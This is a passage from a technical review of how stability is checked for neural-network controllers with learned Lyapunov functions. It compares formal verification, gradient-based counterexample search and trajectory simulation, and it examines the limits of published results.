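½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖².

The sublevel set V ≤ c then contains a ball of radius √(2c)/ν and lies inside a ball of radius √(2c)/μ. Limiting ν/μ therefore limits how elongated the set can be, but too low a limit may stop V from matching a region of attraction that is long and thin. The quadratic form also makes the mixed-integer problem harder to solve. The designs were tested in discrete time on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, each with two state variables. Once the first region passes verification, the method enlarges it one ring at a time without retraining.

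Another approach trains directly on the verifier's bounds. The bounds from α,β-CROWN are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the network weights until the bounds satisfy the conditions being verified, rather than only the values at sampled states. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues report that this made a controller for the drone in a vertical plane five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

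### Errors that a proof does not catch

The proof applies only to the equations the researcher gave the verifier. For the earlier system x' = u with the controller u = −120x, V = x² changes at the rate −240x² in continuous time, so a verifier would quickly prove that V falls. That proof is correct for continuous time, but if the real controller updates every 0.02 seconds, the state moves farther from zero at each update. Verifying the discrete-time system with the controller's real update interval would reveal the problem.

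Researchers can include some model error in the proof by treating a disturbance w as an additional input. For discrete-time systems, the tutorial gives a condition of the form

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds κρ. If V is at most ρ now, it is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ at the next step, so the state stays in the sublevel set as long as it also stays in the box. This covers every disturbance within the limit, but each component of the disturbance adds another edge for the verifier to split, and the result is invariance, not convergence. A disturbance of a kind that the equations leave out remains untested.

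Rounding can also undermine a proof. In single precision, a computed upper bound of −10⁻⁸ on a sum of numbers near 1 does not establish that the true value is negative. Software can avoid this problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Yarbrough and colleagues' guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but their algorithm skips any region whose largest inscribed ball is smaller than a numerical tolerance. The algorithm would miss a violation inside such a region.

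A tolerance in the condition itself can matter more. A simplified example in the tutorial requires only that V(next state) − V(x) be less than a small positive ε, so V can rise slightly at every step, anywhere in the box. The accompanying code is safer because it adds 0.1V(x) to the left side and uses ε = 10⁻⁶. V must then fall wherever it is at least 10⁻⁵, so the tolerance affects only a small region around the target.

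A proof can also be correct but support a narrower claim than its authors make. Yarbrough and colleagues describe their result as stability throughout the box that they checked. Lyapunov's theorem requires a forward invariant set, and a box need not be one. One of their examples is

x₁' = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂' = −x₂,

on the box where both variables lie between −10 and 10. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ initially grows at a rate of 90 and reaches about 8,100 before it returns. The trajectory does converge, but a V that falls inside the box cannot show this, because most of the excursion happens outside. The proof supports convergence only from sublevel sets that stay inside the box, apart from the tiny hole. The epidemic model does not have this problem if its box contains all infection levels from 0 to 1, since its equations keep them in that range.

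### Controllers that did not hold the target

Li and colleagues found different reasons why the targets of the two earlier continuous-time methods were not equilibria. Chang and colleagues' released code uses a network without bias terms, so its output at the origin is always zero. This is right for a pendulum balanced upright, which needs no torque there, but their path-following vehicle needs a constant steering input to stay on a circular path. With zero steering, a vehicle that starts exactly on the path drives straight off it. Someone had already reported the error on the project's public issue page.

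Wang and Fazlyab's method does not constrain the controller's output at the target, and none of the released controllers that Li and colleagues tested had the output needed to keep the system there. One of the two nonzero outputs given earlier, 0.3733, was for the double integrator, a mass that the controller pushes along a line. The maximum push in Li and colleagues' version is 1, so the controller would push a mass at rest at the target away with more than a third of its maximum force.

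A proof with a hole around the target can miss this error. If f is not zero at the target and V has its minimum there, V must rise at some states arbitrarily close to the target, namely those slightly displaced in the direction of the motion, so the full decrease condition fails. If all these violations lie inside the hole, the verifier does not check them. The band theorem still holds, but the further claim that trajectories converge to the target fails.

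A single simulation started exactly at the target would reveal the mistake, because the state would move away at the first step. Random sampling would almost never pick that point, so it is worth adding by hand.

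## Counterexample search, and comparisons of the three checks

Counterexample search uses gradients to look for a state at which V rises. One such state shows that V is not a Lyapunov function, and finding one usually takes far less computation than proving that none exists. The search tests the decrease condition directly, as formal verification does, but it visits only finitely many states, like a trajectory check.

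### How the search works

Li and colleagues search the band between the thresholds c₁ and c₂, where their verifier also has to prove that V falls. The program looks for a state x that makes

min(∇V(x)·f(x), V(x) − c₁, c₂ − V(x))

as large as possible. This value is positive only if all three terms are, so V must be rising at x and x must lie inside the band. The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it climbs:

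1. Draw a batch of states at random from the box.
2. At each state, compute the gradient of the expression with respect to x, with the network weights held fixed, and take a small step in the direction that increases the expression.
3. Move any state that has left the box back to the nearest point of the box.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, and keep every state where the expression is positive.
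5. Restart from a new batch.

Only the smallest of the three terms affects the gradient. If a state lies outside the sublevel set and c₂ − V is the smallest term, the gradient steps move the state inwards. If the rate of change of V is the smallest, they move the state to where V falls more slowly and, if the search succeeds, to where V rises.

This search can work quickly on the spring system. With the invalid V = x₁² + 4x₂², the rate of change of V at (1, 1) is −14, and the gradient of that rate is (−6, −22). Adding 0.05 times the gradient to the state gives (0.7, −0.1), where V rises at a rate of 0.34, so the search finds a violation in one step. With V = x₁² + 1.01x₂², random states rarely hit a violation, but a search from (1, 1) with the same step size finds one after 24 steps.

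Gradient ascent can find even the thin ring of violations in the trapping system. With V = r², the rate of change of V is 2r²(e² − (r − 1)²), where e is 10⁻⁶. Gradient ascent on this function leads to r = 1, in the middle of the ring, from every start beyond r = 0.5. From r = 1.5, it takes about 50 steps of the same size.

The size of a violation is a poor guide to how much it matters. The violation at the end of that search is only 2 × 10⁻¹², yet the controller fails from 75% of the starting states in the disc. Double precision can register a violation this small, but single precision cannot, and a program that ignored violations below 0.001 would discard it.

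### When the search finds nothing

In the trapping system, searches that start closer to the target than r = 0.5 fail. They climb to the target and stop at this local maximum, where the rate of change is zero and every small step away makes the rate negative. These starting points cover a sixteenth of the disc's area. Li and colleagues note in their tutorial that, for optimization in general, gradient descent is fast but typically finds only a local optimum, while the verifier's bounds hold over the whole region.

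Restarts help if enough of them begin at points from which the search can reach a violation. If N independent restarts find nothing, the 3/N bound for trajectories applies to the probability that a restart reaches a violation. The bound does not rule out violations that restarts rarely reach.

A network's output function can also hinder the search. Li and colleagues' V is the output of a sigmoid, whose slope is 0.25 where V is 0.5 but only 0.0099 where V is 0.99. The gradients are therefore small near the edge of the sublevel set, and the search hardly moves unless the program rescales its steps. A search for positive rates also misses violations where the rate of change of V is zero, as it is for the spring's mechanical energy wherever x₂ = 0.

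Published descriptions do not always distinguish a failed search from a proof. *PolarNet* (2026), a paper on a network design for Lyapunov functions, describes a common scheme in which V counts as valid once no counterexample can be found. The scheme covers methods that use satisfiability solvers and one that uses PGD. If a solver such as dReal finds no counterexample, that is a proof, but PGD can miss one by starting in the wrong places or stopping too soon.

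Li and colleagues explain that their verifier's searches inside single boxes are much easier than a search of the whole region, and more likely to find counterexamples that the searches during training missed.

### Searching during training

Counterexamples are also useful as training data. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a program searches for violations, trains the networks on them and then searches again. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) presents CEGIS as a response to the problem that learned certificates are not guaranteed to satisfy their conditions. Early versions for neural controllers, including those by Chang et al. and Dai et al., obtained counterexamples from a satisfiability or mixed-integer solver, so every round of training required a slow computation.

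Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, replaced the solver with PGD, which finds counterexamples with less computation. They concluded that these counterexamples are sufficient to guide training, and that the more computationally demanding verification "only needs to run once post-training". Their procedure actually runs the verifier repeatedly after training to find the largest sublevel set it can prove, but none of those results is used in training.

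They proved regions of attraction for five discrete-time systems. The hardest was a drone that measures distances with a laser and estimates its state from them. This system has eight variables, four for the drone and four for the errors in its estimates, and the proof took 8.9 hours. The proof for a drone with six variables and a fully known state took 1.1 hours. For both drones, the controller had only two layers of eight neurons and V was a quadratic function, so the result does not show that counterexamples found with little compute would be enough for much larger networks.

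Yang and colleagues also used the search to tell when running a verifier would be pointless. Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in a box, including at states outside the sublevel set. Under that requirement, PGD kept finding counterexamples for both drones throughout training. When Yang and colleagues required a decrease only inside the sublevel set, PGD soon stopped finding counterexamples for the laser-guided drone during training.

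Later work kept the counterexample search, which takes little compute, but found that its results are hard to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, note that training on counterexamples does not make the verifier's bounds tight. They therefore trained on the bounds, an approach from the previous section, and split the boxes that still failed during training. For the laser-guided drone, the number of boxes grew from about 44,000 to 20 million.

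At the end of that training, 94% of the boxes passed without further splitting, and α,β-CROWN completed the proof in 0.8 hours instead of 8.9. The proved region had 164 times the volume, or about 1.9 times the width in each of the eight dimensions. The speed depended on starting the verifier from the training boxes. When it started from the whole region, it had not finished after 12 hours. Shi and colleagues also kept PGD as an extra term in the training loss because it removes most counterexamples quickly.

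Ledesma Martin and Pauli return the compute-intensive solver to the training loop. They search for counterexamples with PGD every ten passes through the training data and then attempt a mixed-integer proof. If the proof fails, they add its counterexamples to the training set permanently and repeat the loop until a proof succeeds. PGD does most of the searching, and the solver supplies the violations that PGD missed.

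Li and colleagues' second training stage also uses PGD. It keeps only the worst counterexamples found so far, and extra loss terms prevent V from changing much while the networks learn to remove them. This stage took between 98 and 225 seconds on average for systems with two state variables, 53 minutes for the cart with a pole, and about three hours for systems with six state variables.

### Three checks on the same networks

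Li and colleagues applied the checks to nine systems. Two of the systems had both a generous and a tight limit on the controller's output, which makes eleven settings. They trained five times for each setting, using different random seeds. Every run passed, but the strictest check they report for the claimed region varies by system.

| System | State variables | Strictest check passed |
|---|---|---|
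| Van der Pol oscillator, double integrator, pendulum, path tracking | 2 | Formal verification |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | Formal verification |
| Vertical take-off aircraft, drone in a vertical plane, ducted fan | 6 | Counterexample search |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Trajectory check |

Five successes out of five is a small sample. With 95% confidence, it shows only that training succeeds at least 55% of the time.

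The paper's ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, compares the checks more directly. Li and colleagues used four ways to train networks for the cart and for the drone in a vertical plane. The figures are the percentages of training runs that passed, and they are the same for both systems except in the last row.

| Training | Trajectory check | Counterexample search | Formal verification |
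|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, but with random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, with gradient-guided sampling | 100% | 100% | 100% for the cart, no figure for the drone |

The first two rows show that networks can fail the trajectory check. It rejected every network from two of the four training methods, so passing it gives some information about the controller.

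The third row is the opening section's example of working controllers with invalid Lyapunov functions. Its two zeros amount to one finding, since no correct verifier can prove a condition that has a counterexample. The table does not give the size or position of the violations, so they could be large or confined to tiny regions that hardly affect the motion. The theory of almost Lyapunov functions, covered in the next section, addresses the second possibility.

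The second stage then repaired V in every run. For the cart, networks that had passed only the trajectory check had a formal proof after the repair. Working controllers gave the repair a good starting point, and the search failed when it began from untrained networks. Li and colleagues explain that without a good start, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them.

The repair did not work for the twelve-dimensional drone. The first stage consistently produced a working controller, and more than a million trajectories from the sublevel set all converged. But even after a prolonged second stage, PGD with more steps and restarts could often still find counterexamples. The training time Li and colleagues list for this drone covers only the first stage, which suggests that they report the same kind of networks as those in the third row of the ablation.

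The case also shows that whether a network passes a counterexample search depends on how thorough the search is. Some of these networks would have passed a shorter search. Similarly, the search found no counterexamples for the systems with six variables, but without a proof, a more thorough search might still find one. A report of a passed search should therefore give the number of starts, steps and restarts.

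### A million converging trajectories and ten thousand violations

Niloy and colleagues tested a pendulum with two state variables and a drone with six. For each system, a million trajectories from the sublevel set and a million from the whole region of interest all converged. They also ran a PGD search that ended with a million states in the sublevel set, and about 1% of these, or around 10,000 per system, violated the decrease condition.

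Their pass rule accepts this result because it requires only that the share of violations stay below a small number such as 1%, whereas Lyapunov's theorem allows no violations. Their training procedure also stops once the share of counterexamples falls below 1% and the region has stopped growing, so a final result of about 1% is roughly the training target.

The program tested whether V falls at least as fast as k₃‖x‖², where k₃ is a positive constant, and counted a violation only if V missed this rate by more than 0.001. At some of the 10,000 states, V may have been falling, but too slowly. A smaller k₃ would then remove the violation, and the theorem would still hold. But the tolerance could also hide states where V rises slightly. The search moves states towards violations, so the 1% does not measure a share of volume, and the share among random states is probably lower.

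The search and the trajectories also tested different parts of the claim, which covers every permitted change in the outside quantity. The search varied both the state and the outside quantity and tried every combination of the fastest permitted rates of change, while the trajectories used only one pattern of change for each system.

For the pendulum, that pattern changes at up to 0.1 per second, which is the permitted limit. For the drone, the three components of the outside force change at up to 3.8, 2.8 and 1.9 per second, while the limit is 0.5. The drone's test pattern is therefore outside the set that the claim covers, and none of its two million trajectories used a permitted pattern. Niloy and colleagues present the faster changes as a sign of robustness, and it is encouraging that the controller coped with them. But faster changes are not always harder to handle, because a slow force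 can push in one direction for longer.

They left out formal verification because, they write, α,β-CROWN and LyZNet do not directly support the nested condition it would need. The verifier would have to use membership in their region as a precondition, and checking membership means taking the maximum of V over all values of the outside quantity. They did not give the amount of computation as the reason.

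A simpler condition would avoid the problem. The verifier could check that V falls at every combination of state and outside quantity where V is at most 1, without taking a maximum. This condition is harder to satisfy because it covers a larger set, but it has the same form as the conditions in the previous section. A proof of convergence also needs it. As the outside quantity changes, V may fall at the quantity's current value but rise above 1 at another value. The trajectory then leaves the claimed region and passes through states that the nested condition does not cover. If V falls throughout the larger set, and that set stays inside the region of interest, every trajectory that starts in the claimed region converges.

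Computing time might then become the obstacle. For the drone, the verifier would have to cover six state variables and three force components for each of eight combinations of extreme rates. The cart, with only four variables, already took 21 hours.

### What it means when the checks disagree

The table compares what each check can show, depending on whether the controller works from every state in the sublevel set and whether V is a valid Lyapunov function there. The comparison applies when the simulation is accurate and the trajectory check tests only convergence.

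| Controller | V | Trajectory check | Counterexample search | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Valid | Passes | Finds nothing | Succeeds or runs out of time |
| Works | Invalid | Passes | May find a violation | Cannot succeed |
| Fails from some states | Invalid | May find a failure | May find a violation | Cannot succeed |
| Fails from some states | Valid | Impossible by Lyapunov's theorem | Impossible | Impossible |

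If all trajectories converge but the search finds a violation, V is invalid. The controller may belong in either the second row or the third, because a million trajectories can miss a small set of failures. Li and colleagues' first-stage networks and their twelve-dimensional drone are examples. Niloy and colleagues' systems may also be examples, depending on whether V rises at any of their violations or only falls too slowly.

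Simulating from the counterexamples is a useful next step that takes little compute. In the spring system, every such trajectory converges, so the violations don't reveal a fault in the controller. None of them converge in the trapping system, and a single run with a long enough horizon and an accurate integrator would reveal the failure. Another option is to keep the controller and train a new V for it. If the controller works, a valid Lyapunov function exists, and a proof with the new V would confirm that the controller stabilizes the system.

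If trajectories converge, the search finds no counterexample and the verifier runs out of time, any of the first three rows could apply. The lack of a proof is not evidence against V. For example, *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) presents a method that does not use the system's equations. For a pendulum with a neural controller, the method could neither prove nor refute its candidate, but a verifier based on dReal, which was given the equations, confirmed that the candidate was a true Lyapunov function.

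The fourth row, a failed trajectory alongside a successful proof, cannot occur. If the results appear to show it, the simulation may be inaccurate, the simulation and the proof may use different equations, or the trajectory may be stuck in the region around the target that the proof left out.

### Reporting a region that only trajectories support

The strongest argument for publishing such a region is that the region of attraction is a property of the closed loop, and V is only a tool for describing and proving it. A trajectory check tests the controller that will fly the drone, and an invalid V can still mark out a set of states from which that controller works. If the starting states are sampled uniformly, a million successes support a precise claim about how rarely the controller fails. Anyone can refute the stronger claim that it never fails by finding one state from which it does.

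Requiring a proof would also leave large systems with no published region of attraction. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes formal verification of high-dimensional systems as an open challenge across the field, even with fast graphics processors. Where proofs exist, the proved region can be much smaller than the true one. Yang and colleagues observed that their pendulum converged from many states outside its proved region, and that their laser-guided drone reached its target height from most of the box of starting states.

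Published proofs can also contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues found one in the code of Junlin Wu and colleagues, who in 2023 had reported a verified controller for a vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables. The code was meant to skip only a small box around the target, where every coordinate is below 0.1, but it skipped every state where at least one coordinate is below 0.1, which is about 47% of the region. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not successfully train a controller for the aircraft with it.

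Regions that have passed only a weaker check can't be fairly ranked by size against proved regions. The volume of a proved region depends on how much the verifier could handle, while the other kind can be enlarged until its check begins to fail. A method that skips the proof therefore has a size advantage unrelated to the quality of its controller.

The same problem arises with regions that rest on a counterexample search. The abstract of Li and colleagues' paper reports regions up to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. That figure is for the drone in a vertical plane, where their region passed the search and the trajectory check but has no proof of convergence. The earlier methods, by Yang and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, were designed to produce a proof, and both groups proved a region for this drone in their own papers. The comparison for the cart, where the factor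 is about 330, is fairer because Li and colleagues have a proof for it.

Li and colleagues mark the difference with asterisks in their results table, but the text of their conference slides lists the drone's success rate as 100% without an asterisk. The slides place it next to 100% for Yang and colleagues and 80% for Shi and colleagues.

A fair comparison would apply the same check to every method. Researchers could simulate trajectories for the earlier controllers too, enlarge each region until failures appear, and list the resulting volumes in one column and the proved volumes in another. The factor of 150,000 might then shrink, since the earlier controllers may also work far beyond the regions that their designers could prove. This comparison isn't yet possible for the drone with twelve state variables, because none of the earlier methods that Li and colleagues considered produced a region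 for it.

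## When trajectories can amount to a proof

Even if every simulated trajectory converges, a proof must also cover the starting states between those tested, which requires an extra assumption about the system. In their survey, Samari and colleagues distinguish between statistical guarantees, guarantees that rely on a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance), and guarantees that exploit special structure in the system. The last two can sometimes rule out failure entirely, but a statistical guarantee cannot.

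### Covering a region with sampled states

Suppose the rate of change of V is at most −0.1 at a sampled state and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. The rate then changes by less than 0.1 within a ball of radius 0.01 around the sample, so V decreases throughout that ball. If the balls around all the samples cover a region, V decreases everywhere in it.

The number of samples needed to cover a region grows quickly with dimension. If the region is the cube in which every state variable lies between −1 and 1, and distance is the largest difference in any one variable, then each ball is a cube 0.02 wide and 100 of them fit along each edge. Covering the region takes 10⁴ samples in two dimensions and 10²⁴ in twelve. With Euclidean distance the balls are round, and a cubic grid in twelve dimensions would need about 3 × 10³⁰ samples. A million trajectories of 10,000 steps visit only 10¹⁰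 states.

The limit of 10 must be a proven upper bound, because the largest change seen among samples may be too small. The product rule gives such a bound:

K = M₁L₁ + M₂F.

Here M₁ is the greatest length of the gradient of V, and F is the highest speed |f|. L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of f, and M₂ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) derives this formula and uses it in a theorem described below. For the spring system and its valid V on the disc of radius 1, the formula gives 11.7, although the true value is 2. In twelve dimensions, a bound six times too large would multiply the number of samples by about 2 billion.

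A formal verifier computes new bounds for every box instead of relying on one constant. A single constant for the whole region is especially wasteful near the target, where V falls slowly. In the spring example, V falls at the rate r² at distance r from the target. With the constant 2, a sample at distance 0.01 covers a radius of only 0.00005. With a constant computed for just that neighbourhood, the same sample covers a radius of about 0.0037, roughly a third of its distance from the target. In both cases, the samples can never cover the target itself.

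Researchers have applied such arguments to learned certificates. Boffi and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues, who trained a controller, a Lyapunov function and a barrier function together and used Lipschitz constants to prove the certificates valid. (A barrier function shows that a system stays out of an unsafe region.)

### Letting V rise in small regions

If a trained network violates the decrease condition only in tiny regions, a trajectory might pass through them too quickly for V to rise much. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for what they call almost Lyapunov functions, which fall fast enough everywhere except in small regions.

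The theorem concerns a closed and bounded band of states where c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. For a chosen rate a > 0, call a state bad if V does not fall there faster than aV. The theorem assumes that

1. f and the gradient of V have Lipschitz constants on the band;
2. f is not zero anywhere in the band;
3. V never rises as fast as ac₁;
4. every connected bad region has a volume of at most ε, where ε is below a threshold that depends on the other constants.

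In n dimensions, every trajectory that starts where V < c₂ − hε^(1/n) − gε then stays below c₂. After some time it also stays where

V ≤ c₁ + hε^(1/n) + gε.

The constants g and h depend on the system and V. The volume limit applies to each bad region separately, so there can be many such regions.

The proof follows a trajectory that reaches a state where V is either rising or falling much too slowly. Because the rate of change of V has a Lipschitz constant, every state within some distance γ also lies in the bad region, where V rises or falls too slowly. A disc of radius γ that moves with the trajectory, perpendicular to its motion, therefore stays inside this region and sweeps out a tube. The tube's volume is the size of the disc times the distance travelled, so a small region can hold only a short tube and the trajectory must soon leave. V is falling at a known rate when the trajectory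 enters and leaves, and this rate cannot change much during a short visit, so V ends lower than it began. If the trajectory starts inside a bad region, V can end slightly higher, which the term gε allows for.

The volume calculation requires that the tube does not overlap itself. Liu and colleagues ensure this by limiting how sharply a trajectory can turn, which again requires a speed above zero.

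The assumption that f is never zero rules out a second equilibrium in the band. V wouldn't change at such a state, so the state would be bad, and a trajectory that started there would stay forever, however small the bad region was. Random samples could easily miss that region. V is falling everywhere outside the bad regions, so f can't be zero there. The researcher therefore only has to rule out an equilibrium inside the bad regions, but usually doesn't know where they are. The trapping system from the section on simulation errors has no second equilibrium in such a band, but its bad ring is too large for the theorem to apply.

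Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier version of the theorem that did not assume a nonzero f. Its volume limit was so strict that they could not construct an example in which V rose anywhere.

The example for the newer theorem has two state variables. The state circles the target and spirals inwards, except near the centre of a disc of radius 0.01, where it moves slightly outwards. With V equal to the squared distance from the target, this disc is the only bad region. It fills about 0.020% of the band from V = 0.49 to V = 1, which is below the threshold of about 0.024%. The paper uses the larger of two values where the smaller fits its definition, but the example passes either way. The theorem's formulas imply that a trajectory that starts below V = 0.979 eventually stays below 0.511.

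Random sampling could establish the volume limit in this example. Of a million states drawn uniformly from the band, about 196 would land in the disc. The upper bound on the bad share would be about 0.022% at 95% confidence, which is below the threshold. Liu and colleagues suggest using sampling this way, although the conclusion then holds only with the stated confidence.

In twelve dimensions the theorem is much weaker. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the factor ε^(1/n) is 0.001 in two dimensions but 0.32 in twelve, because a twelve-dimensional ball of that volume has a radius of about 0.31. With the example's limit on the gradient of V, the term hε^(1/n) would be 0.62. The band is only 0.51 wide in V, so the theorem would not cover any starting state.

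The volume threshold also shrinks, because it is proportional to the volume of the moving disc, which has n − 1 dimensions. If the example's other constants stayed the same in twelve dimensions, the threshold would be at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. But any region where V rises would have a volume of at least 3 × 10⁻²⁸, because all the states around the rise are bad too. The theorem would then apply only if V never rose, and Lyapunov's theorem already covers that case. A smoother system or a gentler rise would help, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is conservative.

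To prove convergence to the target itself, they apply the theorem to every band from V = c to V = 2c. Each application shows that V falls by at least a sixth, but the permitted volume shrinks to zero as the bands approach the target. Boffi and colleagues call their own result on learned Lyapunov functions conceptually similar, but say that assuming incremental stability makes their proof much simpler and its constants explicit.

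### Tubes around simulated trajectories

The same kind of argument works for whole trajectories, where it tests the controller directly and doesn't need V. If two trajectories start a distance r apart, then after time t they are at most

r·e^(Lt)

apart, where L limits how fast trajectories can separate. A tube of this radius around a simulated trajectory therefore contains every trajectory that starts within r of it. If the tube ends inside a small region from which convergence is already proven, for example by a quadratic Lyapunov function, all those trajectories converge.

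Suppose the proven region has radius 0.1 and every simulated trajectory ends 0.05 from the target after 10 units of time. Then r can be at most 0.05·e^(−10L). The table shows how many trajectories it takes to cover the region where every variable lies between −1 and 1, with distance again measured by the largest difference in any variable.

| L | Radius covered by each trajectory | Trajectories, 2 state variables | Trajectories, 12 state variables |
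|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 400 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.5 | 0.00034 | 9 million | 5 × 10⁴¹ |
| 1 | 0.0000023 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁶⁷ |

The choice of L therefore matters a great deal. One safe choice is the Lipschitz constant of f, which is 1.62 for the spring system. With that value, the tube would become about 10 million times wider over 10 units of time. The one-sided Lipschitz constant is usually much better because it measures only the part of the relative motion that pushes two states apart. With Euclidean distance, it is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 over the region, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. For the spring system it is zero, so no two trajectories get farther apart than they started.

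How fast the tube widens also depends on the units. A stiffer spring with x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −10x₁ − 5x₂ always converges, but its one-sided constant is about 2.6, so the tube widens about 14-fold in each unit of time. Multiplying the displacement by √10 before measuring distances reduces the constant to zero. Finding good units for a system with many variables is much like finding a quadratic Lyapunov function.

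A rigorous tube must also allow for integration error. For example, backward Euler computes a false trajectory for the trapping system, and a tube around that trajectory would give a false proof.

In work on learning from demonstrations that Boffi and colleagues also cite, Khadir and colleagues required a learned motion to bring nearby trajectories together along the demonstrated paths. They argued from smoothness that the motion also does this in a tube around those paths.

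Far fewer trajectories can be enough when the system has special structure, such as monotonicity, one of the properties Samari and colleagues list. In a monotone system, raising any variable at the start never lowers any variable later. Every trajectory that starts in a box therefore stays between the trajectories from the box's lowest and highest corners. If those two converge to the target, all the others do too, in any number of dimensions.

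The standard model of an epidemic spreading through a network is monotone, because more infection in one place never reduces infection elsewhere. Infection levels can't fall below zero, so if a single trajectory that starts with everyone infected converges to zero infection, that would prove that every other starting point does too. The spring system is not monotone, because a larger initial displacement soon leads to a lower velocity. A drone that corrects a tilt by rotating back is not monotone for the same reason.

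### Sets that trajectories must re-enter

Lyapunov's theorem requires V to fall at every moment. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada, 2026) requires only that V be lower than it is now at some moment within a fixed time τ. The paper calls a set τ-recurrent if every trajectory that starts in it keeps returning, never staying away longer than τ. A trajectory can leave the set, but the one-sided Lipschitz constant limits how far it can get before it returns.

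Let V be continuous, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and let S be a closed and bounded set with the target in its interior. Suppose that for every other starting state x in S there is a time s, no later than τ, at which the trajectory is in S and

V(x(s)) < V(x).

Then every trajectory that starts in S converges to the target. A stronger condition, V(x(s)) ≤ e^(−αs)·V(x), also gives convergence at the exponential rate α if V is bounded above and below by multiples of the distance from the target.

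This makes the invalid candidate x₁² + 4x₂² from the spring example usable. After half a turn, or 3.63 units of time, the state is −0.163 times its starting value, so V is 2.7% of what it was at the start. The brief rise in V along the way does not matter.

The candidate doesn't have to be learned. Siegelmann and colleagues prove that the plain distance from the target satisfies the exponential condition for any exponentially stable system, provided that τ is long enough and α is below the system's true rate. They can therefore test convergence without searching for a Lyapunov function.

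The test combines this idea with a tube. With the target at the origin, the program simulates one trajectory from x and looks for a time t, no later than τ, at which

e^(αt)·(|x(t)| + r·e^(Lt)) ≤ |x| − r.

The bracket on the left is the farthest any trajectory in the tube can be from the target at time t. The right side is the closest to the target that any of them could have started. If the inequality holds and the whole tube is inside S at time t, every starting state within r of x satisfies the exponential condition.

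In the spring system, where L = 0, a check at the end of the half-turn covers a ball whose radius is a fixed share of the starting point's distance from the target. This share falls from 37% for α = 0.05 to 6% for α = 0.4, which is close to the system's true rate of 0.5. Proving faster convergence therefore takes more trajectories.

The size of each ball is proportional to its distance from the target, so the program can arrange the starting states in layers, with cells a third as wide in each successive layer inwards. In d dimensions, each layer starts with 3^d − 1 cells, and the program splits any cell that fails into 3^d smaller ones. For the spring system on the square from −1 to 1, with α = 0.05, splitting every cell once is enough, so each layer needs 8 × 9 = 72 trajectories. Seven layers (504 trajectories) cover everything more than 0.001 from the target, and thirteen (936 trajectories)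 cover everything more than a millionth away.

The 504 trajectories prove that every trajectory from the square eventually stays within about 0.007 of the target. They don't prove convergence to the target itself, because they leave out a small ball around it. A quadratic Lyapunov function could prove convergence inside that ball, as in formal verification.

Siegelmann and colleagues give a general bound on the number of trajectories. Suppose that the distance from the target is never more than C·e^(−λt) times its starting value. To cover all starting states between distances ε and R, the method needs at most

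N = ln(R/ε) · 3^(d+1) · (2.718d/β) · (2 + C^((1−β)/β))^(d/β)

trajectories, where β = (λ − α)/(λ + L) must lie between 0 and 1. For the spring example the bound is about 13,600, so it can be far from tight. It grows only with the logarithm of the precision, whereas the count that Boffi and colleagues derive grows as a power of it. The comparison is not quite like for like, because this method chooses its own starting states and needs a value for L.

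The bound still grows exponentially with dimension, as the table shows for R/ε = 1,000. The middle column is the limit for a system that converges extremely fast (β = 1). The last column uses C = 2 and β = ½, which could describe a system with λ = 1, L = 0.5 and α = 0.25.

| State variables | Trajectories, most favourable limit | Trajectories, C = 2 and β = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,100 | 520,000 |
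| 4 | 1.5 million | 2.4 billion |
| 6 | 180 million | 8 × 10¹² |
| 12 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²³ |

Siegelmann and colleagues turn the test into two algorithms that check many cells at once on a graphics processor. The first takes a region and finds the best rate α it can prove there. For each cell, it computes the rate that the trajectory proves for the whole cell and the rate for its centre alone. It splits the cells with the lowest proven rates until the gap between the two rates is small in the worst cell. The second algorithm takes a required rate and looks for the largest region where that rate holds. It keeps the cells that pass, splits those that fail, and finally removes any cell whose trajectories don't return to the region it found.

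The comparison between the first algorithm and SOSTOOLS, a program for sum-of-squares proofs, used systems with random quadratic terms. The region was the cube where every coordinate lies between −0.7 and 0.7, excluding points within 0.01 of the target.

| State variables | Strength of quadratic terms | Proven rate, trajectories | Proven rate, SOSTOOLS | Time, trajectories | Time, SOSTOOLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
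| 2 | 0.3 | 0.422 | 0.360 | 8.3 s | 0.97 s |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.442 | 0.247 | 37.9 s | 1.06 s |
| 2 | 1 | 0.336 | 0.223 | 102.6 s | 0.94 s |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.309 | 49.5 s | 54.9 s |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 88.4 s | 276.1 s |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.213 | 130.8 s | 632.6 s |

The trajectory method proved a faster rate in all six cases. It was much slower than SOSTOOLS with two state variables but faster with three.

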